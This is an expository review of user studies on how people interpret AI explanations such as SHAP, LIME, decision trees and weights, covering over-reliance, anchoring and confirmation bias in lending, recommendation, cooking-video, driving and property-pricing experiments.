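Suppose a loan applicant has low income and high debt. Revealing the low income first raises the prediction by 0.15, from 0.25 to 0.4, and revealing the high debt then raises it by 0.30, to 0.7. If the debt is revealed first, it adds 0.15 and the income adds 0.30. Each condition's SHAP value is the average over the two orders, (0.15 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = +0.225, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.25 to 0.7.

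For an applicant with low income and low debt, the prediction is 0.1. If income comes first, it again gets +0.15, and low debt then takes the prediction from 0.4 to 0.1, a change of −0.30. If debt comes first, it gets −0.15, and low income then changes nothing. The averages are +0.075 for income and −0.225 for debt. The same calculation gives the values for the other two kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Prediction | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
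|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.70 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.10 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| High income, high debt | 0.10 | −0.225 | +0.075 |
| High income, low debt | 0.10 | −0.075 | −0.075 |

SHAP gives low income a value of +0.075 for the applicant with low debt, although that prediction would have been 0.1 at any income. SHAP guarantees a value of zero only for an input that never affects the model's predictions. Income does affect predictions for applicants with high debt, and the calculation includes the effect of income when the applicant's debt is still unknown.

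A lender might conclude from the applicant with low income and high debt that low income adds 0.225, and from the applicant with high income and low debt that low debt subtracts 0.075. Applying both conclusions to an applicant with low income and low debt gives 0.25 + 0.225 − 0.075 = 0.40, which is four times the AI's prediction.

Collecting more cases would not solve the problem, because one fixed number per condition cannot represent a rule that depends on how the conditions combine. On average, low income and high debt each add 0.15, while high income and low debt each subtract 0.15. A lender who used these averages would predict a risk of 0.55 for applicants with both problems, where the AI predicts 0.70, and an impossible risk of −0.05 for those with neither.

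SHAP values are also a poor guide to what would change a prediction. If the applicant with low income and high debt earned more, the predicted risk would fall by 0.60, far more than the 0.225 that SHAP assigns to income. For the applicant with low income and low debt, earning more would not lower the predicted risk at all.

These mistakes come from using a local explanation as if it were global. A more accurate calculation would not prevent them, because every number in the table is already correct. Training in machine learning does not reliably prevent misreadings of SHAP charts either, and Kaur and colleagues found such misreadings among data scientists. People also misread other formats. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people what they could and could not conclude from four kinds of explanation. The models were simple enough to explain faithfully,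 so any error was the reader's. People understood feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundaries best, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from them most readily. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

### Adding accuracy or adding detail

If people go wrong because an explanation leaves things out, a fuller one might help, but it might also overwhelm them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested this with a music recommender in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, which distinguishes soundness from completeness. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. In these terms, the lending table was sound but incomplete, because it gave correct SHAP values but did not describe how the inputs combined.

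The recommender first found the 15 people, out of about 200,000 listeners, whose taste best matched the artists a participant had named, and took 20 more artists from their listening. Then 100 decision trees voted on songs by those artists, using features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommendations, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had chosen each song. The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

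| Explanation | Account of the song choice | Account of the rest of the system | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, certainty, flowchart of the whole process | Three of the four highest scores |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | Five similar listeners | Among the worst |
| Unsound but complete | A substitute rule with one feature | All 15 similar listeners, certainty, flowchart | Second-highest average |
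| Medium on both | One substitute tree | Ten similar listeners, certainty | Mostly near the bottom |

Completeness seemed to help more than soundness, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest one to overload people. Participants with sound explanations spent much of their time on the complicated sheets about individual songs, and looked at the flowchart only about half as often as those with the one-feature rule. But oversimplifying also had drawbacks. The three lowest trust scores came from people given the one-feature rule, and one of them complained about its constant use of loudness: "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that."

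All 17 participants at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs. The best score was 8.4. The ranking of the four versions is tentative because each group had only four or five people and there were no statistical tests. One or two talkative participants could have changed it.

Newer evidence suggests that how an explanation presents detail matters as much as how much it includes. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared summaries with detailed accounts of the data behind an AI system. People shown all the detail at once were not consistently better at criticising the system than people shown a summary. People who could open the detail step by step took in much more, and reported about the same mental effort as those who read summaries. Users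 still felt most comfortable with the summaries.

### Which formats help people predict the AI

Two experiments from 2026 compared explanation formats on larger samples and studied how people reasoned with each. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim first listened to 20 students think aloud as they predicted an AI's output, then tested 335 people online. The AI used five inputs to sort wines, incomes or areas of forest into two types. One group never saw explanations. Another saw importance scores, which showed how strongly each input supported the prediction but not which type it supported. A third saw signed attributions, with red bars towards one type and blue bars towards the other. In each session, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then completed test cases with and without the explanation.

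| Correct forward simulations | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions visible | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance scores visible | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed attributions seen earlier, now hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores seen earlier, now hidden | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Never saw explanations | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Signed attributions reliably improved forward simulation on all three datasets while people could see them. Importance scores did so only on the income dataset. However, people can score highly with signed attributions without understanding much, because more blue than red in the bars means the AI has probably chosen the blue type. On the forest dataset, people got 94.7% right with the bars and 56.6% without them, and the latter score was no better than that of people who had never seen any.

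The researchers report that explanations kept helping participants after being hidden, but their detailed comparisons support this only weakly. Of the six possible comparisons with the group that never saw explanations, only the one for importance scores on wine shows a reliable advantage. Ten practice cases may be too few to learn from.

The students' comments pointed to four strategies:

- **Adding up influences:** estimating how far each input pushes towards either type and choosing the side with the larger total.
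- **Matching on the important inputs:** recalling earlier cases with similar values for whichever inputs the explanation marks as important in this case.
- **Matching on a fixed few inputs:** picking one or two inputs that seem to matter in general and ignoring the explanation.
- **Matching on the scores alone:** learning, for example, that the answer is type 1 whenever vinegar taint is more important than alcohol, whatever their actual values.

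Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated each strategy with a small model of memory, in which old cases fade and similar cases count for more, and looked for the simulation that best matched each participant's answers. When participants saw signed attributions, everyone whose answers did not look random matched the adding-up strategy. When they saw importance scores, only 37–39% matched it, although it was the most accurate strategy, and 22–35% appeared to ignore the explanation. Importance scores do not show direction, so people had to remember which way each input pushed the decision, and many used an easier method.

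The simulations closely reproduced the groups' average scores, but that is weaker evidence about how any one person reasoned. They also predicted individual answers better than three standard machine learning models. However, on a measure that penalises models for extra adjustable parameters, two of those three did better than the simulations for people who saw signed attributions. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants.

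The same team's other experiment, *Rules or Weights?* (2026), was about global explanations. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether people understand rules or linear weights better. In this experiment, 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, using a small decision tree, a list of weights by which to multiply the input values before adding them up, or a random alternation of the two. Each explanation matched the AI's classification in 90% of cases.

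Seeing the decision tree raised people's forward simulation scores from 63.9% to 78.7% for mushrooms and from 63.9% to 74.8% for wine, compared with trials in which the same people worked without it. Seeing the weights made no reliable difference. But for wine, people who had learned the weights scored 72.3% with them hidden, against 63.9% for those who had learned the tree. Many people with weights seem to have skipped the arithmetic and remembered only that, say, high alcohol pushed towards type 2. A tree is harder to use from memory, because someone who forgets one threshold may take the wrong branch.

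The better format also depended on the AI's task. For mushrooms, participants scored 78.7% with the tree visible and 65.6% with the weights visible, probably in part because the inputs' effects were less linear, and a weighted sum represents such effects badly. The low-income, high-debt rule is an extreme case, since a tree with two questions would describe it exactly. Some of what participants knew with the explanation hidden may have come from feedback, because they learned the AI's answer after every forward trial, and the experiment had no comparison group that never saw an explanation.

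Participants did much worse when they had to change one input to flip the AI's prediction, which is close to what a refused loan applicant wants to know. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms the formats did not differ reliably. In the preliminary interviews, some people repeated a change from an earlier case, such as raising the alcohol, without checking that it suited the new one. The researchers' simulation suggests that people with rules used this strategy in about 43% of trials, and that it was the least accurate of the strategies.

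## Cooking videos: how first impressions shape a user's picture of the system

People build their mental models of an AI system from the cases they see, so the order of those cases may matter. A loan officer who first sees applications the AI handles well could form a different view of it from a colleague who first sees its mistakes. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), Nourani, Roy and colleagues varied this order in an experiment with a system for searching cooking videos. They also varied whether users saw explanations, to find out whether these would correct a misleading first impression.

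### Checking the kitchen's rules

Participants imagined that a restaurant owner wanted to know whether staff followed the kitchen's rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards." They had 30 videos to search, six for each weekday. They chose an action, object and location from menus, for example peeling an onion anywhere, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. Participants could watch any video before answering yes or no for each rule.

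Four rules involved things the system recognised well, such as carrots. Another four involved things it often missed or reported wrongly, such as pineapples, and a ninth checked that participants were paying attention. Everyone had the same rules, but about half saw the system's strengths first and the rest saw its weaknesses first.

About half of each group also saw explanations when they opened a video. Highlights under the progress bar marked the segments that had counted most towards the system's answer. Clicking a segment showed the three most probable combinations of action, object and location, and bars for the system's confidence in each item. A neural network first labelled each frame, and a probabilistic model then corrected the labels using patterns in how activities follow one another. The explanations came from the probabilistic model.

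Afterwards, participants estimated how accurately the system detected particular items. They also did a forward simulation test, in which they predicted whether the system would match each of 12 video stills to a query and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. Of the 116 students, 110 passed the attention check. The researchers plotted the four groups' results without printing the averages, so the table gives the direction of the reliable differences.

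| Group | Participants | Errors on the rules | Estimates of the system's strengths | Confidence in predicting the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths first, no explanations | 29 | More | Closer to the truth | Higher |
| Strengths first, explanations | 28 | More | Closer to the truth | Higher |
| Weaknesses first, no explanations | 27 | Fewer | Too low | Lowest |
| Weaknesses first, explanations | 26 | Fewer | Too low | Higher |

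Order had a modest influence, explaining about 6% of the variation in errors and a similar share of the variation in estimates. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good start led to automation bias. A bad start made people rely on themselves, which protected them from the system's mistakes but left them with too low an opinion of it.

The evidence for over-reliance is indirect, because the researchers did not report how often participants accepted a wrong answer from the system. They inferred over-reliance from participants' errors and from how much participants said they had used the explanations. Those who saw strengths first reported using them more, but the statistical test treated three ratings from each of 54 people as if they came from 162 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Tiredness could also have contributed to the errors, because people who saw strengths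 first reached the difficult rules at the end, and the researchers did not break the errors down by rule.

It is also doubtful that a good start produced a better mental model overall. Nourani, Rahman and colleagues (2020) reported in *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI*, the first paper on the experiment, that the system was more than 92% accurate on each of its strengths. Someone who thinks highly of the system in general will therefore estimate its accuracy on those items almost correctly without knowing which items it handles well. People did not estimate the system's weaknesses or predict its output reliably better in one order than in the other.

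The weaknesses were also hard to judge because any video the system missed stayed in the usually longer list of non-matches, where few people would look for it. A wrongly reported match was easier to catch, since the user could open the video and see the mistake.

Explanations had no reliable effect on errors or on estimates of the system's abilities, and did not weaken the effect of order on either. People predicted the system's output correctly 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without them, where guessing would give 50%. But as with the lending table, people felt they understood more than they did. Those with explanations were more confident in their predictions, most clearly among people who had seen the system's weaknesses first.

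People with explanations made fewer queries per rule and about the same number of errors. The explanations may have saved them work, but these groups also had better thumbnails, which showed the most relevant frame of each video instead of the middle one. The thumbnails alone could have made some queries unnecessary.

### Anchoring or sensible learning

Nourani and colleagues describe the effect of order as anchoring. But someone who has seen a system fail four times in a row should think poorly of it, at least until more evidence arrives. A simple rule for learning from a small sample starts the user at 50% and adjusts with every answer:

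estimated accuracy = (1 + correct answers seen) ÷ (2 + all answers seen)

The estimate is 5/6 (83%) after four correct answers and 1/6 (17%) after four wrong ones. If each user then sees four answers of the other kind, both end at 5/10 (50%). A large difference halfway through is reasonable, but under this rule it should disappear once both users have seen the same evidence. The students gave their estimates at the end, after working through the same rules, so a lasting difference looks like anchoring.

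However, the students chose their own queries and videos, so they may not have seen the same evidence even though they had the same rules. Suppose the user who starts with four correct answers then checks less carefully and notices only two of the four wrong ones. The estimate is then 5/8, or 63%, even though this user gives every observed answer equal weight. Checking less after a run of successes saves effort, and it may be reasonable when mistakes do little harm. It can also turn into confirmation bias if the user looks mainly for cases that fit the early impression.

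*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026) removed this freedom to choose. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues showed 359 people the same 40 blurred photographs of faces, each with a box where an AI had supposedly located the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Overall, the box was right in 60% of the photographs for everyone. In one group the AI's accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, in another it fell from 80% to 40%, and in the third it stayed at 60%.

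The order made little difference. Participants' final boxes covered about three-quarters of the face in all three groups, and their ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical. The effect was clearest on difficult photographs where the AI had placed the box wrongly. On these, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the AI's box by 19%, compared with 24% in both other groups. So early errors made people rely on the AI slightly less, but early successes did not make them rely on it more than a steady mix of successes and errors did. The cooking experiment had no group with a steady mix, so it cannot show whether a good start increased participants' errors or a bad start reduced them.

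In a second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and heard that the AI was being updated in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations after the update, which would be sensible because an updated system may behave differently.

These results favour a small anchoring effect, but the tasks differ. People can look for a face in a photograph without help, but few would want to watch 30 cooking videos in full, so the students had more reason to depend on the system. Pesenti and colleagues also showed everyone the boxes that served as explanations, so they could not test whether explanations weaken a first impression. A better test would use a task that people cannot easily do alone, show everyone the same answers in different orders, and reveal after each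 one whether the system was right. If people's estimates of its accuracy differed halfway through but matched by the end, they would be learning sensibly, whereas a remaining gap would point to anchoring.

Nourani and colleagues recommend introducing a system through its strengths while occasionally showing and explaining its errors. This is a reasonable compromise between their two findings, but they did not test it.

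### Users' picture of their own skill

Whether people follow advice also depends on how good they think they are without it. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate their own performance. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked whether it leads people to reject good advice from an AI. Their 249 crowd workers answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer to each, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct, and the researchers grouped them by comparing this estimate with their actual score.

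| First six questions | Underrated themselves | Were accurate | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Anyone who accepted all the AI's answers would have scored 67%. People who overrated themselves scored far less, which He and colleagues blame on under-reliance. The bottom row suggests that, besides being reluctant to take advice, these people were bad at telling good advice from bad, because they also gave up most of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong.

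Part of the difference also comes from how the researchers formed the groups. Suppose two people each estimate that they got four questions right. If one got three and the other five, the first counts as overrating themselves and the second as underrating themselves, although they have the same opinion of their ability. Rejecting correct advice lowers a person's score, which makes them more likely to land in the overrating group. The table therefore shows that overrating oneself and under-reliance go together, but not that the first causes the second.

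Half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the five passages that had most influenced the AI's answer. The explanations made no reliable difference to accuracy or reliance, including among people who overrated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the passages were hard to use because readers still had to work out how they formed an argument.

Between the first six questions and the last six, about half of the participants took a tutorial. It gave them the correct answers to four questions and a handwritten explanation of each mistake they had made. Afterwards, among people who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

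The effects on decisions were mixed. The 50 tutorial participants who had overrated themselves went from 46% correct to 51% after the tutorial. When the advice was wrong, they kept 52% of their own correct answers, up from 29%. Neither improvement met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. The 37 who had underrated themselves fell from 73% correct to 55%.

Some of this would probably have happened without a tutorial. Many people who underrate themselves on six questions were lucky on those six, so their scores will tend to fall on the next six, while unlucky people's scores will tend to rise. The before-and-after figures cover only people who took the tutorial, so they cannot separate its effect from luck. The fairer comparison is between everyone assigned to the tutorial and everyone assigned to go without it. On the last six questions, these two groups showed no reliable difference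 in accuracy or reliance.

He and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline among people who had underrated themselves. The tutorial may have made them overconfident, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by exposing its mistakes. The second explanation fits the data poorly, because these people agreed with the AI in 68% of cases before the tutorial and 70% after it. They followed about as much advice as before, but less of it was correct.

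*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tried to improve people's picture of the AI instead. The researchers gave 234 people a debugging exercise meant to show them the AI's strengths and weaknesses at spotting fake reviews. The exercise didn't make their estimates of the AI's performance more accurate or improve their reliance on it. Participants tended to underestimate the AI but were optimistic about how well they and the AI would do together. The researchers advise against leaving users with a bad first impression of an AI's weaknesses. This is consistent with the cooking video study, where students who saw the system's failures first gave low estimates.

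### Explanations in automated driving

Manger, Vogl and Riener (2025), in *Cognitive Biases in User Interaction with Automated Vehicles*, looked for several biases at once among 34 people who were not experts on automated driving. Participants first drew their mental model of an automated vehicle by arranging icons and connecting them with arrows. The researchers classed 16 drawings as detailed and 18 as less detailed based on the number of icons and connections, which does not measure whether the drawings were accurate.

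Participants then judged by gut feeling whether each of 24 statements about automated driving was true. Half were false. People believed 40% of the short statements, 60% of those that gave a reason why something happens, 67% of those with statistics, and 71% of those that described how something works. The researchers call this a truthiness effect, the tendency to believe a claim because it feels true.

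However, each type used different statements. One short falsehood was that autonomous vehicles are climate-neutral, which many people would doubt with or without an explanation. To isolate the effect of explanations, the researchers would have had to show the same claim to some people with an explanation and to others without one. The paper also reports that people with less detailed models believed more of the statements, 53% against 46%. Those figures cannot both be right, because the overall average was 59%.

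In the last part, participants watched eight clips of about 20 seconds from real drives with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. In four of them the car did something wrong, such as overtaking into oncoming traffic. In some clips the display showed only a map of the surroundings and the car's current manoeuvre, while others added written and spoken explanations. Participants rated how appropriate the car's actions were on a scale from −2 to +2. The wrong actions averaged −0.14 without explanations and +0.56 with them.

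Manger and colleagues conclude that their participants did not develop automation bias, but also treat the higher rating as a possible sign of it. It would be a serious drawback in a car if explanations made people more willing to approve of a dangerous manoeuvre, but this experiment provides only weak evidence that they do. Each clip seems to have appeared with only one type of display, so the clips themselves may account for the difference. The averages should also be treated with caution, because one of those reported for the need to intervene, −2.06, lies outside the scale. How detailed people's mental models were made no reliable difference to any of their ratings of the clips.

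## Investors and estate agents: explanations that change beliefs about the world

The mental models discussed so far have been users' pictures of an AI system, but people can also read an explanation as a claim about the world. A loan officer who sees that existing debts lowered an applicant's score learns about the AI, and may also draw conclusions about people with debts. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, warn against drawing such conclusions. If an explanation lists being over 56 among the reasons for predicting long unemployment, then being over 56 raised the algorithm's output, but it does not follow that age keeps people out of work.

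*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested whether people take this step, and whether they keep the new belief once the AI is gone. It distinguishes two ways new information can affect a person's mental model of a subject. In maintenance, people fit the information into their existing beliefs, and may hold those beliefs more firmly afterwards. In building, they restructure the model because the information does not fit. Building takes more effort and is less comfortable, so people may avoid it.

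### Lending to strangers

In the first experiment, 607 lay people played an online investment game. For each decision, the investor had 10 units of money, which counted towards their pay, and could keep them or lend them to a stranger. A stranger who received the loan held 30 units and could either keep them all, leaving the investor with nothing, or return 10, which the researchers doubled to 20. An investor who only wants to maximise expected earnings should therefore lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%. The strangers were real people who had made their choice in an earlier study.

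Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience, agreeableness and whether the borrower had older siblings. The researchers chose traits with no obvious connection to repayment, so that few investors would start with strong opinions. Everyone first made ten decisions without help. They then made 20 decisions about new borrowers, this time seeing an AI's prediction of whether each would repay. One group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw a LIME explanation, with a coloured bar for each trait. Finally, everyone decided again about the first ten borrowers, in a new order and without the AI. Nobody learned during the experiment which borrowers had repaid.

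| Share of decisions that were right | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made decisions worse, and decisions stayed worse after the explanations were removed. This was not because people thought less of the AI, since both groups expected it to be right about 71% of the time, close to its actual 69%.

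The researchers estimated how strongly each trait influenced the decision to lend. People who saw only predictions gave the traits less weight while the AI was available, then returned to roughly their old weights. People who also saw explanations gave the prediction 27% less weight and shifted their attention between traits in line with the bars.

| Trait | The AI's use of it | Effect of explanations while visible | Effect afterwards |
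|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong sign against repayment | Weight up 240% | Weight up 149% |
| Patience | Strong sign of repayment | Weight up 95% | Weight up 59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | Weight down 45% | No reliable change |

The explanations did the most harm when they concerned competitiveness, and they appeared to confirm what investors already believed. Investors were wary of competitive people before they saw the AI, lending to 56% of the most competitive borrowers and 70% of the others. This wariness had little basis, since 77% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 80% of the others.

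In some cases, the AI predicted that a highly competitive borrower would repay despite the long bar counting against them in the explanation. Investors who saw explanations refused 46.5% of these borrowers, while those who saw only the prediction refused 21.2%. The accuracy figures for these cases imply that all these borrowers repaid, so every refusal was a mistake.

The mistake is double counting, because the AI's prediction already takes competitiveness into account. Suppose 70% of borrowers repay on average, and the AI subtracts 20 points for a borrower's competitiveness and adds 10 for patience. The result is 60%, so the AI predicts repayment. An investor who sees the long bar for competitiveness and subtracts another 20 points gets 40% and refuses the loan. The explanation may describe the AI's calculation correctly and still lead to a worse decision than the prediction alone.

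Once the AI was no longer available, investors who had seen explanations lent to 45% of the most competitive borrowers, compared with 55% in the other group. Both groups lent to about 68% of the remaining borrowers, but the first group was less accurate about them, at 59.5% against 62.8%, so competitiveness cannot explain the whole loss. These breakdowns are also hard to reconcile with the overall scores, because one group's figures imply that more than a third of the borrowers were highly competitive, while the other's imply that hardly any were.

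The size of the loss also depends on how many borrowers repaid. Nearly four in five did, so an investor who lent to everyone would have been right more often than the AI. Anything that makes investors more cautious will therefore tend to lower their accuracy. If most borrowers had kept the money, the same distrust of competitive people might have made investors more accurate.

Investors initially gave agreeableness by far the most weight, although the AI hardly used it. They relied on it less while the explanations were visible, then went back to their old habit. Bauer and colleagues conclude that people strengthened beliefs that the explanations confirmed and kept those that the explanations contradicted. But memory could produce the same pattern. Over 20 decisions, investors may have remembered the long bar beside competitiveness and forgotten the very short one beside agreeableness. The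 researchers inferred beliefs from lending decisions, so they could not tell these accounts apart.

### What a balcony is worth

In the second experiment, the researchers asked about beliefs directly. A German estate agents' association helped them recruit 153 property professionals, who had worked in the industry for 13.8 years on average. The professionals estimated the asking price per square metre of flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and whether the district's share of Green party voters was below average, average or above average.

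For four flats, the experts used sliders to state how many euros each of these facts added to or subtracted from an average price of €9,600, and rated their confidence. They then estimated prices for eight other flats. One group had no aid, another saw the predictions of an AI trained on 4,975 listings, and a third group saw both the predictions and SHAP values in euros. Finally, everyone repeated the slider task without help.

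Between the two slider tasks, the experts' beliefs about each fact changed by an average of €166 without aid, €165 with predictions and €299 with explanations. The €166 is how much people's answers vary when they answer the same question twice. Predictions did not increase this variation, which makes sense because a single price does not reveal how much the AI added for the balcony.

Bauer and colleagues describe the change with a simple updating rule:

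posterior = a × prior + (1 − a) × explanation

The prior is the belief before seeing the explanation, the posterior is the belief afterwards, and a is the weight given to the prior, between 0 and 1. Someone with a = 1 ignores the explanation, and someone with a = 0 adopts it completely. With a = 0.7, an expert who thinks a balcony adds €200 and then sees a SHAP value of €600 will now think it adds 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 600 = €320.

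The researchers estimated the weights on the prior and on the explanation separately, so the two did not have to add up to one. Seeing SHAP values raised the weight on the explanation by about 0.25 and lowered the weight on the prior by about as much, so these professionals did learn from the explanations.

But they learned selectively. The researchers counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the expert thought that a balcony raised the price and a balcony also raised the AI's predicted price.

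| Expert's confidence in the prior | Weight on SHAP values that conflicted with it | Weight on SHAP values that agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.344 | 0.451 |
| Higher | 0.145 | 0.446 |

Ignoring the other terms in the equation, a displayed value of €600 moves a confident belief by about €268 if the two agree and by only €87 if they conflict. For less confident beliefs, the difference between agreement and conflict was not statistically significant. The right-hand column is nearly the same in both rows, so confident experts responded no more strongly than others to explanations that agreed with them, but were more resistant to explanations that conflicted.

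The role of confidence is less certain than it appears from the table. Agreement raised the weight by 0.301 for confident beliefs and by 0.107 for the others. The difference between these increases is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The 222 confident beliefs also came from at most 59 people, each of whom contributed several.

Bauer and colleagues worry that selective learning will drive users apart. For instance, recruiters who already think women are less productive might learn from an explanation that counts being female against an applicant, while their colleagues ignore it. The estimates from the estate agents suggest that selective learning preserves disagreements without making them larger. Take two confident experts, one of whom thinks that a large Green vote adds €300 and the other that it subtracts €300. Both see a SHAP value of +€600. With a weight of about 0.5 on the prior,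 the first ends up at roughly +€418 and the second at −€63. The gap between them shrinks from €600 to about €480, but it would have shrunk to €300 if the second had given the explanation as much weight as the first. The equation also includes a fixed bonus for agreement, too uncertain to rely on, which would leave the gap almost unchanged.

### Prices in Chemnitz

The researchers then asked each expert to price one more flat without any aid, this time in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany. The AI's training data included no flats there, and the researchers found that the main predictors of price differed considerably from those in Frankfurt and Cologne.

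| Average estimate per square metre | District with few Green voters | District with many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No aid earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 |

The experts who had seen explanations seem to have applied what they learned about Green voters in Frankfurt and Cologne to Chemnitz. In the first two cities, the SHAP values had been about +€652 for a high share of Green voters and −€613 for a low share, a spread of €1,265. In Chemnitz, the experts' estimates for the two kinds of district differed by €2,952, even though flats there were much cheaper. Most of the effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most.

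The statistical evidence for these differences is weaker than their size suggests. The explanation group differed from both other groups at the usual 5% significance level for districts with few Green voters, but only at the looser 10% level for districts with many. Each expert priced a single flat, so the averages compare different people, probably no more than about 30 in each cell.

There was also no statistically significant change in how close the estimates were to actual prices. The experiment therefore shows that explanations in one market can alter decisions in another, but it does not show that they make those decisions worse. Someone with no better information about Chemnitz could reasonably start from what seemed to hold in two other German cities. Doubling the effect is harder to defend for people who know that the eastern market is different.

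### When it makes sense to doubt an explanation

Bauer and colleagues describe the estate agents' selective learning as confirmation bias. In their account, someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with a prior belief. *Conservative Updating* (2021) formally defines confirmation bias in a similar way, as putting more weight on one's prior after disconfirming news than after confirming news, and the confident experts fit that definition.

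The experts were not necessarily irrational. Equal weighting is right if the person knows how reliable the source is, but the experts had to work this out as they went along. An agent who has sold flats for 14 years and reads that balconies lower prices may have learned something about balconies or about how reliable the AI is.

An agent can use Bayes' rule to account for both possibilities at once. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is a good source, which gets the direction of an effect right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is no better than a coin toss. The table shows the probability the agent should assign to the AI being a good source after one explanation.

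| Agent's certainty that balconies raise prices | After the AI agrees | After the AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 57% | 40% |
| 90% | 62% | 26% |

In the bottom row, the AI's disagreement halves the agent's trust, so the agent should also give less weight to the AI's other explanations. An agent with no opinion about balconies learns nothing about the AI's reliability. A rational person would therefore discount contrary explanations more when confident, and Bauer and colleagues present this same pattern as evidence of bias.

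Several theoretical papers make versions of this argument. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) argues that Bayesian updating is consistent with the classic finding that people with opposing views read the same evidence as support for their own side. According to *Mathematical models of confirmation bias* (2022), discounting data need not be irrational, but it can preserve a belief despite a great deal of contrary evidence. In the model in *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), a rational person will generally pay more for further information after a contradiction than after a confirmation. The estate agents had no chance to seek further information and could only accept the SHAP value or discount it.

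People do seem to judge advisers in roughly this way when they have no feedback. In Pescetelli and Yeung's *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers. Half never learned the right answers but could still tell better advisers from worse ones. The researchers propose that people use agreement in place of feedback, and give it more weight when they feel sure of their own answer.

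When there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, the method works because agreement rises with the adviser's accuracy:

chance of agreeing = own accuracy × adviser's accuracy + (1 − own accuracy) × (1 − adviser's accuracy)

If their mistakes are independent, someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54%. But an adviser who makes exactly the same mistakes as they do will always agree with them, despite being right only 70% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung found that correlated errors distorted people's trust. This may have happened to the lay investors with competitiveness, since they saw it as a warning sign and the AI's explanations also presented it as one.

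Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found something similar with AI. When people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended partly on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. This effect changed once they learned the model's overall performance. An economic model by Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang suggests that when people judge sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in whom they trust, and can make them overconfident.

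Explanations that match people's own reasoning can raise their confidence, even when they are doing their ordinary jobs. In Wan and colleagues' field experiment, counsellors at a European public employment agency saw an algorithm's rating of each jobseeker's risk of staying out of work for a year or more, then gave their own. At three of the six job centres, they also saw the six inputs that SHAP ranked as most important. The researchers used the counsellors' final ratings to infer which inputs they relied on. Explanations raised counsellors' confidence by 0.28 points more, on a five-point scale, when at least four of the six inputs shown were among those the counsellors relied on than when none were.

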